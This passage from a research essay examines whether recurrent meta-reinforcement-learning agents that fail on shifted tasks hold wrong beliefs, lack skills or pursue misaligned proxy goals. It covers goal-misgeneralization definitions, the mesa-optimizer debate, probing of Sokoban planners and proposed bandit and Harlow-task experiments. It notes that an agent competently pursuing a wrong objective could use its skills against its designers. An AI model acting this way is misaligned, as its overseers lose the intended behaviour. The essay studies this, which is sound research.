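Finally, the agent needs evidence that it can use. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that the activations of an RL² network act as a belief about which task the agent faces. To test this, they trained a second kind of agent and erased its memory after every episode. After the first episode, they told this agent which task it was in. They reasoned that if this substitution makes no difference, the ordinary agent's memory carries the identity of the task.

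The experiments used two environments with only two tasks each. In a bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both kinds of agent guessed once and then chose correctly, for an average reward of 9.5 out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched during the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. The results fit the hypothesis, but these environments only require an agent to identify which of two tasks it is in. The experiments also compared only behaviour, so they show what information is enough to produce that behaviour, not how the network stores the information.

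Alver and Precup use the same idea to explain failures that others had reported. In their view, RL² agents do badly when rewards are sparse because an agent without rewards cannot work out which task it is in. They also discuss a 2018 result in which an RL² agent that had learned to walk a simulated ant forwards could not walk it backwards. They attribute this to the agent's inability to form correct beliefs about a task outside its training. The agent might equally have lacked the skill of walking backwards. It might even have acquired a misaligned goal of going forwards. The failure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

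### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three criteria for their examples:

1. Misgeneralization: the model behaves well in training and then badly in the new setting, without further training.
2. Robust capabilities: the model visibly retains clear capabilities in the new setting.
3. Attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task that the model performs almost optimally in the new setting.

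The second criterion excludes models that stop acting competently. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, and they classed this as a capability failure.

Their formal definition also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if it needs little tuning to perform the task well, relative to learning it from scratch. An experimenter could check this on an RL² agent by unfreezing its weights after the test and resuming training on the changed tasks. If performance recovers quickly, the agent probably had the necessary skill. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

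Langosco and colleagues use a statistical definition. They compare two kinds of explanation for a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did. One treats it as an "agent" that pursues some reward function R, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows some fixed policy d:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

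Each η is a prior probability, meaning how plausible a reward function or policy is before anyone looks at the behaviour. Each sum gives the probability of the trajectory under one kind of explanation. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the agent explanation makes the trajectories more probable than the device explanation does. Unlike Shah and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal.

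Bandits are a weak testbed under this definition. An agent that pulls red a hundred times in a row might be pursuing red levers, but the simple rule "always pull red" predicts its behaviour perfectly. If the priors favour simple policies, the device explanation will be more probable. Pulling one lever is also hardly the non-trivial task that Shah and colleagues ask for. A grid with walls would give stronger evidence. If an agent finds its way around new obstacles to a red object wherever the experimenter places it, a policy that reproduces its movements without reference to a goal has to be complicated.

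Neither definition separates wrong goals from wrong beliefs. An agent that pursues reward and skilfully travels to where reward used to be can meet all three criteria of Shah and colleagues, and trajectories that suit a different reward function would satisfy the definition of Langosco and colleagues too. For many purposes this is reasonable, since competent behaviour in the wrong direction is dangerous either way. But the belief explanation is the natural first guess for an agent trained to infer its task from rewards, so a claim about its inner objective needs more. An experiment on an RL² agent would have to show that:

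- the agent earns less reward on the changed tasks than the Bayesian benchmark does;
- it keeps the skills it needs, including the skill of changing course when rewards change;
- it persists well beyond the benchmark after clear evidence within the lifetime, by more than its shortfall on training tasks would predict;
- a goal that the experimenter named in advance predicts what it does, including on further tasks where that goal and simple habits call for different actions.

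An agent could meet all of these conditions without being a mesa-optimizer, since Hubinger and colleagues reserve that term for models that search internally. Competent pursuit of a proxy is at most indirect evidence of such a search.

### Whether these networks contain an optimizer

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued about whether recurrent meta-reinforcement learning had already produced mesa-optimizers. Work by Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the founding paper with Wang's group, prompted the debate. Some readers were struck that a network could develop its own learning algorithm and saw this as evidence that mesa-optimization would be common and hard to avoid.

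Critics replied that the result follows from elementary theory. In a bandit, the current observation doesn't reveal which arm is better, so any good policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so we should expect it to find one that does this. On this view, an agent that uses its reward history is no more remarkable than one that looks at the ball in a video game. The critics objected to treating this behaviour as evidence that the network's weights encode a search, because many different programs could produce it. They didn't object to calling it a learned learning algorithm.

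The other side pointed out that experienced machine learning researchers had presented the result as a discovery. They also argued that an agent that quickly finds its way through unfamiliar mazes seems to be doing something that deserves to be called search, and that the network's behaviour on the two-step task looked like planning.

The two-step task is the better test, because neuroscientists developed it to distinguish planning from simple repetition. In the modified version that Wang and colleagues used, each first action led to its usual state with probability 0.75, and the better state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. They measured how often the agent repeated its first action after each combination of outcome and transition. If an agent simply repeats what worked, its choice should depend only on whether it got a reward. An agent that uses a model of the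 task should also take into account whether the transition was the usual one, and the network followed this pattern perfectly.

As Wang and colleagues acknowledged, the pattern has other possible explanations. An agent can produce it without planning, by following a rule with four entries. After a reward in X, the agent chooses the action that usually leads to X, and after no reward in X, it chooses the other action. The two entries for Y work the same way. An agent following this rule never compares possible futures, but its choices depend on both the reward and the route in exactly the way that neuroscientists attribute to planning. The rule works because the transition probabilities are the same in every lifetime, so training can build their consequences into the weights.

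Alver and Precup find the result unsurprising for a related reason. To update its belief about which task it is in, an agent must in effect use a model of how actions lead to states and rewards. Its behaviour would then depend on the task's structure even if it never planned ahead.

One participant in the 2020 discussion distinguished between an agent that already knows what to do in each of many environments, and only needs to find out which one it is in, and an agent that acquires new abilities during a lifetime. Bandits, the two-step task and the environments of Alver and Precup only require the agent to identify its environment. The difference is one of degree, and mazes could fall somewhere in between.

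The critics seem to be right that the behavioural evidence doesn't show that these agents search. Low regret, adjustable learning rates and the two-step pattern show only that the agents use past rewards well. But the critics haven't shown that the agents don't search, either. An experimenter in 2018 could have tested for a misdirected goal without settling that question, since a network that doesn't search could also have learned to favour red levers.

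### What internal measurements could add

Behaviour alone may not be enough to separate an agent's beliefs from its values, and looking inside the network could help. The basic tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations. The method dates from 2016, so it was available for the first RL² agents.

An experimenter could train a probe on a frozen agent's activations to predict which lever, red or blue, is more likely to be better given the outcomes so far. Suppose the agent keeps pulling red when blue is better. If the probe's output still favours red, the agent may have failed to update. If the output favours blue, a wrong belief becomes a less likely explanation.

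A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. When Mikulik and colleagues compared networks' internal states with those of the ideal agent on bandits, even untrained networks' states corresponded closely. They suspect that a large random network maps almost every history to a different internal state and so retains the relevant information by accident. An experimenter should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network, and should also change the activations directly to see whether the agent's choices change.

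Later work on Sokoban shows how much such measurements can reveal. Sokoban players push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents use a convolutional LSTM network that runs several rounds of computation before each move. Like RL² agents, they are recurrent and are trained without an explicit model of the environment. But the goal of Sokoban never changes, so they don't have to learn from reward which task they are in.

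In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the observed board alone, so the network had apparently computed this information. The decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by altering these representations. They think the agent's method strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at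 the same time.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how much the decoded information influences behaviour. They edited the activations so that a probe would predict a different move, and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. The F1 score measures how accurately the probes predict, with 100 being perfect.

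| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The first probe's success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues counted success in any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. The other probes also predicted much of what the agent would do, but editing what they read had little effect. An experimenter who relied on prediction alone could easily have misidentified what was guiding the agent.

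Whether the network searches remains unsettled. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found that the network has a plan that guides its behaviour and improves with more computation, but they found no sign that it holds several plans at once or has a mechanism for comparing them. They conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reconstructs much of how a Sokoban network represents its future moves and builds its plan.

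In these studies, it was easier to decode what an agent was going to do than what it valued. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to train a probe to find the value of each plan, but failed. A small bandit agent might be easier to read, since it has only two levers to compare. Even then, a probe for expected payout would measure the agent's beliefs, and an experimenter would have to infer its values from how it acts on those beliefs.

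## Changing the statistics of the tasks after training

Changing how often each action is rewarded is the simplest way to find out what a frozen agent does when its beliefs are wrong. Wang and colleagues did this in 2016 by training agents on one family of two-armed bandits and testing them on others. Some of the agents did badly, but the results can be explained without a wrong goal, because an agent that pursued only reward could make persistent errors on the same bandits.

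### Bandits with linked arms

Wang and colleagues used five families of bandits. In four of them the two payout probabilities add up to 1, so a failure on one arm is evidence in favour of the other.

| Family | Payout probabilities of the two arms |
|---|---|
| Independent | each drawn separately between 0 and 1 |
| Uniform | p and 1 − p, with p drawn between 0 and 1 |
| Easy | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.75 and 0.25 |
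| Hard | 0.6 and 0.4 |

They trained agents on each family and tested them on the others, and found that:

- agents trained on linked arms did about as well as Gittins indices on linked arms, and better there than agents trained on independent arms;
- training on any linked family hurt performance on independent arms;
- training on easy or medium bandits transferred well to the uniform family and to hard bandits, where these agents did as well as agents trained on hard bandits, or slightly better;
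- training on hard bandits transferred relatively poorly to the other linked families.

The published results seem to come from the best five training settings, picked separately for each pair of training and test families. If so, typical agents probably transferred less well than those results suggest.

To see which of these failures a wrong belief could explain, consider an ideal agent that is certain that one arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but doesn't know which is which. A reward from the left arm or a failure on the right arm is nine times as likely when left is the better arm as when right is. The agent can keep a single score k, adding 1 for each of these outcomes and subtracting 1 for a failure on the left or a reward from the right. The odds that left is better are 9^k to 1. As with the red and blue levers, the agent has no reason to explore, so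 it pulls left when k is positive, right when k is negative, and either at random when k is zero.

An ideal agent for medium bandits would multiply the odds by 3 instead of 9, and one for hard bandits by 1.5, but the sign of k would still determine every choice. By symmetry, the sign of k would also determine every choice for the uniform family. Ideal agents would therefore play identically whichever of the four linked families they had trained on.

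So a wrong belief of this kind can't explain why training on hard bandits transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents trained on hard bandits may be more constrained by prior knowledge, perhaps because the original problem was hard to solve. The difficulty of the problem seems the likelier explanation, because pulling at random loses 0.4 of a reward per pull on easy bandits but only 0.1 on hard ones, which gives the outer loop much less to learn from. Agents trained on easier bandits also matched or slightly beat agents trained on hard bandits when both were tested on hard ones. An ideal agent trained on hard bandits couldn't be beaten on them, so the agents trained there seem to have failed to learn the skill.

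The poor results on independent arms are different, because there the ideal agent itself goes wrong.

### How an ideal agent gets stuck

The ideal agent's rule works as long as one arm gives a reward more than half the time and the other less than half. When the two reward probabilities are independent, they are both above one half or both below it in half of all bandits. The following results for this case are calculations of the ideal agent's behavior, not results from trained networks.

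Suppose the arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The agent still believes that one of them pays 0.1.

1. The score starts at zero, so the agent pulls an arm at random. The outcome favours the better arm if that arm gives a reward or the worse arm fails. The probability of this is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55. With probability 0.45, the outcome favours the worse arm.
2. If the score favours the better arm, the agent pulls it. Each pull moves the score one step further from zero with probability 0.9 and one step back with probability 0.1.
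3. If the score favours the worse arm, the agent pulls that one. The score moves away from zero with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2.

The agent changes arms only if the score returns to zero. When each step leads away from zero with probability s, and s is more than one half, the probability r of ever returning from one step away satisfies

$$r = (1-s) + s\,r^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{1-s}{s}$$

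The score either steps straight back, or moves one step further out and then has to come back twice. This gives a return probability of 1/9 for the better arm and 1/4 for the worse one. After each tie, the agent therefore settles on the better arm for good with probability 0.55 × 8/9 ≈ 0.489 and on the worse arm with probability 0.45 × 3/4 ≈ 0.338. Otherwise it returns to a tie and starts again. The share of lifetimes in which it ends up on the worse arm is

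$$\frac{0.45 \times \tfrac{3}{4}}{0.55 \times \tfrac{8}{9} + 0.45 \times \tfrac{3}{4}} \approx 0.41$$

Playing longer would not correct the agent's mistake. A hundred pulls of the worse arm would yield roughly 80 rewards and 20 failures, a score of 60 in that arm's favour. The agent's odds that this is the better arm would then exceed 10^57 to 1.

If the arms pay 0.4 and 0.3 instead, the agent never settles. Pulling either arm mostly produces failures, and each failure is evidence for the other arm. A pull of the better arm moves the score towards that arm by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and a pull of the worse arm moves it towards the better arm by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In the long run these movements must cancel out. If f is the share of pulls on the worse arm, then

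$$-0.2\,(1-f) + 0.4\,f = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The same two methods give the results for other pairs of arms.

| Arms pay | What the ideal agent does | Long-run share of pulls on the worse arm | Reward lost per pull | Lost by pulling at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | settles on the better arm | 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | settles on the worse arm in 41% of lifetimes | 41% | 0.041 | 0.05 |
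| 0.9 and 0.6 | settles on the worse arm in 17% of lifetimes | 17% | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | keeps switching | 33% | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | keeps switching | 43% | 0.043 | 0.05 |

An agent can persist in an error and look competent without having a misaligned goal. When the agent pulls the worse of two good arms a hundred times, it looks competent because it collects a reward on 80% of its pulls and never switches. An observer might conclude that it values that arm for its own sake, but it is maximizing reward as well as anyone could with its beliefs.

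An experimenter in 2018 could have used these numbers as predictions. They would train agents on easy bandits, freeze the weights, and then test the agents on two arms with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, swapping the arms' sides between lifetimes. If the agents end up on the worse arm about 41% of the time, whichever side it is on, their beliefs explain the result. But the ideal agent's beliefs can't explain agents that end up on the left arm in nearly every lifetime, and the experimenter would then have to look for a learned habit or a preference for the left.

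Trained networks might also differ from these numbers for uninteresting reasons. Mikulik and colleagues found near-ideal behaviour on the training distribution, which doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. A network trained on easy bandits rarely needs to tell a score of 10 from a score of 60, so a few failures in a row might make it switch when the ideal agent would stay.

### Reversing the reward in the middle of a lifetime

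Changing the payouts before a lifetime starts leaves an agent with false beliefs that the evidence may never correct. Changing them during the lifetime can provide much clearer evidence. The Harlow task, in which an agent has to find out which of two photographs gives a reward, would suit such an experiment. The experimenter would train agents on the original task, where the rewarded photograph never changes within a lifetime, then freeze the weights and swap the rewards of the two photographs after round three of ten.

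In the original task, a successful agent learns everything it needs from the first round. Later outcomes only confirm what it already knows, so the outer loop does not select for any particular way of using them. Several rules therefore earn the maximum reward in training but produce different behavior after the swap.

| What the agent has learned | What it does in the seven rounds after the swap |
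|---|---|
| Choose the same photograph after a reward, the other after a loss | loses once, then wins six times |
| Weigh up the outcomes of all rounds equally | loses three or four times, then wins |
| Remember the first outcome and ignore later ones | loses all seven times |
| Seek out the photograph that was rewarded at first, whatever it pays now | loses all seven times |
| Nothing that works after an unexpected loss | loses once, then wins and loses at random |

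The agent that weighs all outcomes equally has three rounds of evidence for the old photograph, so after three losses its evidence is tied. It then guesses, and loses a fourth time if it guesses wrong. An agent that chooses at random after its first loss also loses about four times, but its losses are scattered. The experimenter should therefore record the order of the losses as well as their number.

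An agent that loses all seven rounds may be pursuing reward but firmly believe that rewards never change. It may instead lack the skill to change its mind, or its goal may be to reach the photograph that was rewarded at first. The Bayesian benchmark doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because a loss after three wins was impossible in training. Bayes' rule gives no answer when the evidence has probability zero under every task the agent considers possible.

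The experimenter could fix this by making the rewards slightly unreliable, so that in training the right photograph is rewarded 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. An ideal agent would then weigh all outcomes equally, and three rounds of evidence for the old photograph would take an average of 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 further rounds to cancel out. An agent that kept choosing the old photograph for much longer than this would depart from the benchmark. Longer lifetimes would make such a departure easier to detect. The example bandit agents whose play Mikulik and colleagues illustrate were trained on lifetimes of 20 steps and still behaved almost ideally over 30.

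Two controls would narrow down the explanation further.

**Brief retraining** tests for a missing skill. The experimenter unfreezes the weights, trains the agent on lifetimes with swaps, and compares its progress with that of a new network trained on the same lifetimes. The comparison is necessary because the agent's eventual recovery would be weak evidence that it already had the skill. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) points out that gradient descent keeps improving a model on a new task, however much that task differs from the training tasks, whereas a recurrent network's learned way of adapting may not. If the old agent learns to follow the swap far sooner than the new one, it probably had most of the skill already. But retraining could also have changed its beliefs or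 its goal, and this control can't distinguish between those two.

**Training with occasional reversals** addresses the agents' beliefs. The experimenter trains a second group of agents with a swap in 1% of lifetimes. Rewards are reliable again in this version, so a loss after a win can only mean that the photographs have swapped, and an agent that pursues reward should switch after a single loss. An agent that ignores a swap after round three loses six rounds it could have won, which lowers its reward for that lifetime by 12 units. The average loss over training is 0.12 units per lifetime, out of about 9 that a perfect agent earns from the photographs. The outer loop might therefore leave a preference for the old photograph in place.

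It might also fail to teach the agent to switch at all. As with the levers of other colours, the experimenter could check this by adding many lifetimes that have a grey background and frequent swaps. If an agent switches promptly on grey but loses seven times in a row on the usual background, there is a serious possibility that it is pursuing the old photograph, though it might instead have an exaggerated belief that swaps never happen on that background.

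Recurrent agents could probably learn to switch. Wang and colleagues trained agents on restless bandits, whose payouts jumped during a lifetime, and the agents adjusted well. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment on the same ability in animals, in which Hattori and colleagues studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Learning within a session depended on the activity of recurrent circuits there, while learning across sessions depended on changes in synapses. A frozen network can learn only in the first way, and brief retraining restores the second.

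The Harlow task has a weakness as a test of goals. Every lifetime uses new photographs, so an agent can't carry over a preference for a particular object. Choosing "the photograph that was rewarded at first" is a possible goal but a strange one, and it would usually be simpler to say that the agent remembers the first outcome. If the agent promptly switched photographs, the result would be more informative, because it would rule that goal out.

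### How recurrent agents fared on unfamiliar tasks

Later researchers tested recurrent agents on much larger changes. Often the agents simply stopped performing well, which reveals little about their objectives.

In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) trained RL² on two control problems at a time and tested it on a third. They compared it with their own MetaGenRL, which learns a formula for training other networks. In HalfCheetah and Hopper the agent controls a simulated walking robot, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. The scores are average returns, so they can only be compared within a column.

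| Training problems | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah and Hopper | RL² | 5180 | 289 | −479 (unseen) |
| HalfCheetah and Hopper | MetaGenRL | 2185 | 2439 | 18 (unseen) |
| LunarLander and HalfCheetah | RL² | 2218 | 5 (unseen) | 283 |
| LunarLander and HalfCheetah | MetaGenRL | 2552 | 2363 (unseen) | 258 |

RL² scored 283 on LunarLander when it had trained on it and −479 when it had not. It did poorly on Hopper even after training on it, as Packer and colleagues had also found, and lost almost all of that performance when Hopper was new to it. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that the learning rule inside RL² was "entirely overfitted" to its training problems. They attribute this to the same weights having to encode both the policy and the learning rule.

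The comparison with MetaGenRL is unequal, however, because MetaGenRL trained a new network on each test problem, using up to a million steps, while RL² had to adapt with frozen weights. Hopper and LunarLander also have so little in common that no agent could work out how to control one from evidence gathered on the other. The collapse of RL² is a capability failure and provides no evidence about its goals.

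Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, changed the tasks more gradually. Their simulated robots had to walk to a target, move through wind, locate an object or push a block. Ajay and colleagues then moved the targets or strengthened the wind step by step. They compared RL² and two related methods, VariBAD and HyperX, with their own method, which trains several RL² agents for different amounts of change and then selects the one that suits the test tasks. All the methods got worse as the change grew, but theirs got worse much more slowly, even though they retrained the others on 250 lifetimes of the test tasks.

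Brief retraining may therefore be an unreliable control. Since 250 lifetimes were not enough to close the gap on these robots, slow recovery might mean only that the new tasks were difficult. Ajay and colleagues also prove, for a simplified search problem, that an agent's extra regret can be infinite if its training distribution leaves out the tasks it later meets, but is finite if training includes those tasks even rarely. This fits the earlier argument for including rare exceptions in training.

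We can't tell from a collapse in performance whether an agent misjudged its task or judged it correctly but couldn't act on that judgment. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) investigated the first possibility by examining how several meta-learners represent tasks internally. One of these, VariBAD, computes an explicit belief about which task it faces. In their test, a four-legged robot had to walk to goals at distances outside the training range. VariBAD and two other methods separated the training goals well but scattered the new goals or got their directions wrong.

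This is what a wrong belief should look like inside a network, and an experimenter could use a probe to look for it in an RL² agent. But Kim and colleagues' evidence consists of two-dimensional pictures of high-dimensional representations. Such pictures can distort distances and don't show whether a misplaced representation caused the wrong behaviour.

Two studies found partial success on tasks that differed from those in training, though they used transformers and language models instead of small recurrent networks. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), a transformer trained on small maps of Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid with holes in it, was tested on 50 larger maps. It started out worse than on familiar maps and had limited success, but it improved with practice. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested language-model agents on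 household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. After training on four kinds of chore, agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning succeeded at two new kinds 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Both groups did considerably worse than on the familiar chores, where they averaged about 94% and 83% respectively.

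These intermediate results are the most promising for studying goals, because the agents still find their way around but earn less reward than they could. Results from language models are harder to interpret, because the text they were trained on before any reinforcement learning may have described the new task.

Theory offers only loose limits on how bad the losses can be. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the expected drop in reward between training and test tasks by a sum of three terms. Two of them reflect how much the learner's parameters depend on the particular training tasks it met. The third depends on the change in the tasks:

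$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,D(P_{\mathcal M}\,\|\,Q_{\mathcal M})}{(1-\gamma)^2}}$$

D measures how much the training distribution P differs from the test distribution Q, and γ is the discount factor. Liu divides D into changes in starting states, in the effects of actions and in rewards. Training on more tasks from P doesn't shrink the term containing D. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no agent can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) over an endless task, and the term exceeds that limit once D is above one half. For larger changes, the bound doesn't rule out the agent losing all its reward. The bound also doesn't distinguish between wrong beliefs, missing skills and wrong goals.

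### Whether this is only overfitting

A sceptic could object that all these failures are ordinary overfitting. Machine learning models often do badly on data unlike their training data, and people don't usually explain this by saying that the model has a different objective.

Overfitting does explain some of the results. Kirsch and colleagues trained on two problems at a time, so unsurprisingly the network learned something specific to those two. But overfitting usually means fitting the accidents of a training sample, which leads to worse performance on new examples from the same distribution. Wang's bandit agents did well on new bandits of the kind they had trained on. Mikulik and colleagues found that training moves such agents towards ideal behaviour for their distribution and then keeps them there. More training on easy bandits should therefore bring the rate at which an agent gets stuck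 on arms that pay 0.9 and 0.8 closer to 41%.

An experimenter could test for overfitting by training groups of agents on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 different tasks from the same distribution, for the same number of steps, and then giving them all the same changed tasks. If the errors shrink as the number of training tasks grows, the agents had been overfitting. If the errors approach those of the Bayesian benchmark, the agents are reasoning sensibly from the false assumption that the task statistics haven't changed. If the errors in every group stay larger than the benchmark's, neither explanation is enough.

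The sceptic might then use "overfitting" more broadly, for anything that works only on the training distribution, which would include a misaligned inner objective. The word would then describe when an agent fails but not what it does instead, which is the important part. An agent that stumbles about and one that skilfully collects the wrong objects may lose the same amount of reward, but only the second could use its skills against its designers' intentions.

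To answer the broader objection, an experimenter would have to predict the direction of the errors. They could train two groups of agents on tasks with the same payouts but different proxies, such as a red marker for one group and a blue marker for the other. Both groups might do equally badly on test tasks where neither marker is correlated with reward, but if each group headed for its own marker, a general weakness outside the training distribution couldn't explain the difference. A wrong belief about the markers still could, so to rule that out, the agents would also have to keep heading for their markers well after the benchmark had stopped doing so.

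Training on a wider range of tasks is the obvious remedy for overfitting, but it isn't always easy to apply. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) varied the range of training tasks for MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which learns starting weights that gradient descent can adapt quickly to a new task. In one simple task, the agent had to move a point to a goal. When the goal coordinates were between −0.5 and 0.5, all five training runs converged. When they were between −2 and 2, a range that covered every test goal, only one of five did. MAML works differently from RL², so the numbers may not carry over, but the result shows that broader training can leave an agent without basic competence. An experimenter who widened the training tasks to cover everything in the test might end up with agents too unskilled for anyone to tell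 what their goals are.

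## Exploration habits carried into tasks where they do not pay

An RL² agent carries exploration habits into each new task, as well as expectations about payouts. Exploration serves the outer-loop objective only by increasing reward later in the lifetime.

The trained agent may explore because it expects to benefit, but it may also explore out of habit or seek information for its own sake. All of these agents earn the same reward as long as exploring increases reward, so an experimenter can distinguish them only on tasks where it doesn't.

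### Buying information in an eleven-armed bandit

Wang and colleagues built an eleven-armed bandit in which the best strategy gives up some reward on the first pull to find the best arm. One of the first ten arms, the target, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target. Rewards are deterministic, and the program picks a new target at random for each lifetime of five pulls.

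On the first pull, a candidate arm gives an average reward of 1.4, and the information arm gives only 0.55. The trained agent pulled the information arm anyway, then pulled the target for the rest of the lifetime. Thompson sampling never pulls the information arm, even with the correct starting beliefs, because it only pulls arms that might be the best one. UCB did even worse because it tries every arm once, even after finding the target.

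Checking first earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. An agent that searches the candidates one by one has found the target by pull k with probability k/10, so on average it earns

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(1 + 4\cdot\frac{k}{10}\right) = 11.0$$

If the reward for the target is t instead of 5, checking first earns 0.55 + 4t and searching earns 3.5 + 1.5t, so checking is better only if t is greater than 1.18.

| Target pays | Check first | Search one by one |
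|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 6.5 |
| 1.18 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| 1.1 | 4.95 | 5.15 |
| 1 | 4.55 | 5.0 |

Trying one or two candidates before checking is not the best strategy at any of these payouts. The threshold depends on the discount factor. Wang and colleagues trained this agent with a factor of 0.8, which makes later reward count for less and raises the threshold to 1.30 (calculated).

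### Why lowering the payout is not enough

An experimenter might freeze the trained agent, lower the target's payout to 1.1 and see whether the agent still checks first. It probably would, but so would an ideal agent. The program erases the agent's memory between lifetimes, so at its first pull the agent has no evidence that the target has lost its value. By the time it sees a payout of 1.1, it has already given up reward to get that information. The agent would make the same choice in its thousandth lifetime of this kind, so the experimenter would learn nothing about its goal from the choice.

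A reward of 1.1 would also have posed a technical problem, because the network in this experiment had a separate input for each possible reward and none for 1.1.

Both problems disappear if the agent has several episodes in which to discover that information has become a bad buy:

1. Each lifetime has six episodes of five pulls, and the agent's memory carries over between them.
2. The program picks a new target arm for every episode, but the target's payout stays the same throughout a lifetime.
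3. The target pays 5 in 99% of training lifetimes and 1.1 in the other 1%.
4. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and runs only lifetimes in which the target pays 1.1.

In the first episode, the Bayesian benchmark checks before searching because it expects a target worth 5. After it pulls the target and receives 1.1, it searches one by one in the five remaining episodes. An agent that goes on checking loses 0.2 per episode, or 1 per test lifetime. Such lifetimes are so rare in training that the habit lowers the average return per training lifetime by only 0.01, out of about 122, so the outer loop puts almost no pressure on the agent to lose it.

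This design makes it easier to tell a wrong goal from a wrong belief than the red and blue levers do. With the levers, an agent with an exaggerated belief in red could keep pulling red for a long time without having a wrong goal. In this design, a single reward of 1.1 rules out a target worth 5, however confident the agent was before. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, since an agent that checks in every episode then receives 1.1 on each of its four other pulls, the last of them just before the next episode.

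It is harder to rule out that the agent lacks a skill it needs. It may never have learned that the reward stays the same between episodes, or it may misjudge a difference as small as 0.2. As with the grey background in the Harlow task, the experimenter could check for these gaps by adding many training lifetimes with a green background, in which the target gives a reward of 1.1 half the time.

An agent that stops checking on green but not on the usual background might be following a routine of pulling arm 11 first, or it might be seeking information. Both kinds of agent would keep checking when the target is worth 1.1, because they still don't know which arm is the target. The experimenter could tell them apart by marking the target on the screen at the start of an episode, so that pulling arm 11 would reveal nothing new.

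| What guides the agent | Target pays 1.1, no mark | Target pays 5, marked |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | stops checking after the first episode | does not check |
| Information | keeps checking | does not check |
| Routine | keeps checking | keeps checking |

The agent would need some training lifetimes with marked targets to learn what the mark means. These lifetimes should be rare, because a needless check reduces reward by 4.45 per episode in them, and the outer loop would otherwise train the routine away before anyone could observe it.

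### Mazes in which agents went on exploring

Duan and colleagues observed something close to a persistent exploration habit in 2016. Their agent had to find a target in a maze, and neither the maze nor the target changed during a lifetime. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.04 for every step, so 25 wasted steps cancelled out the reward. An ideal agent would explore in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards.

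Duan's group trained the agent in 5-by-5 mazes, with two episodes per lifetime. They tested it on 1,000 new layouts, added 9-by-9 mazes, and extended each lifetime to five episodes. The results come from their best training run, and the path lengths cover only episodes in which the agent reached the target.

| Episode | Steps, small mazes | Success, small | Steps, large mazes | Success, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
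| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
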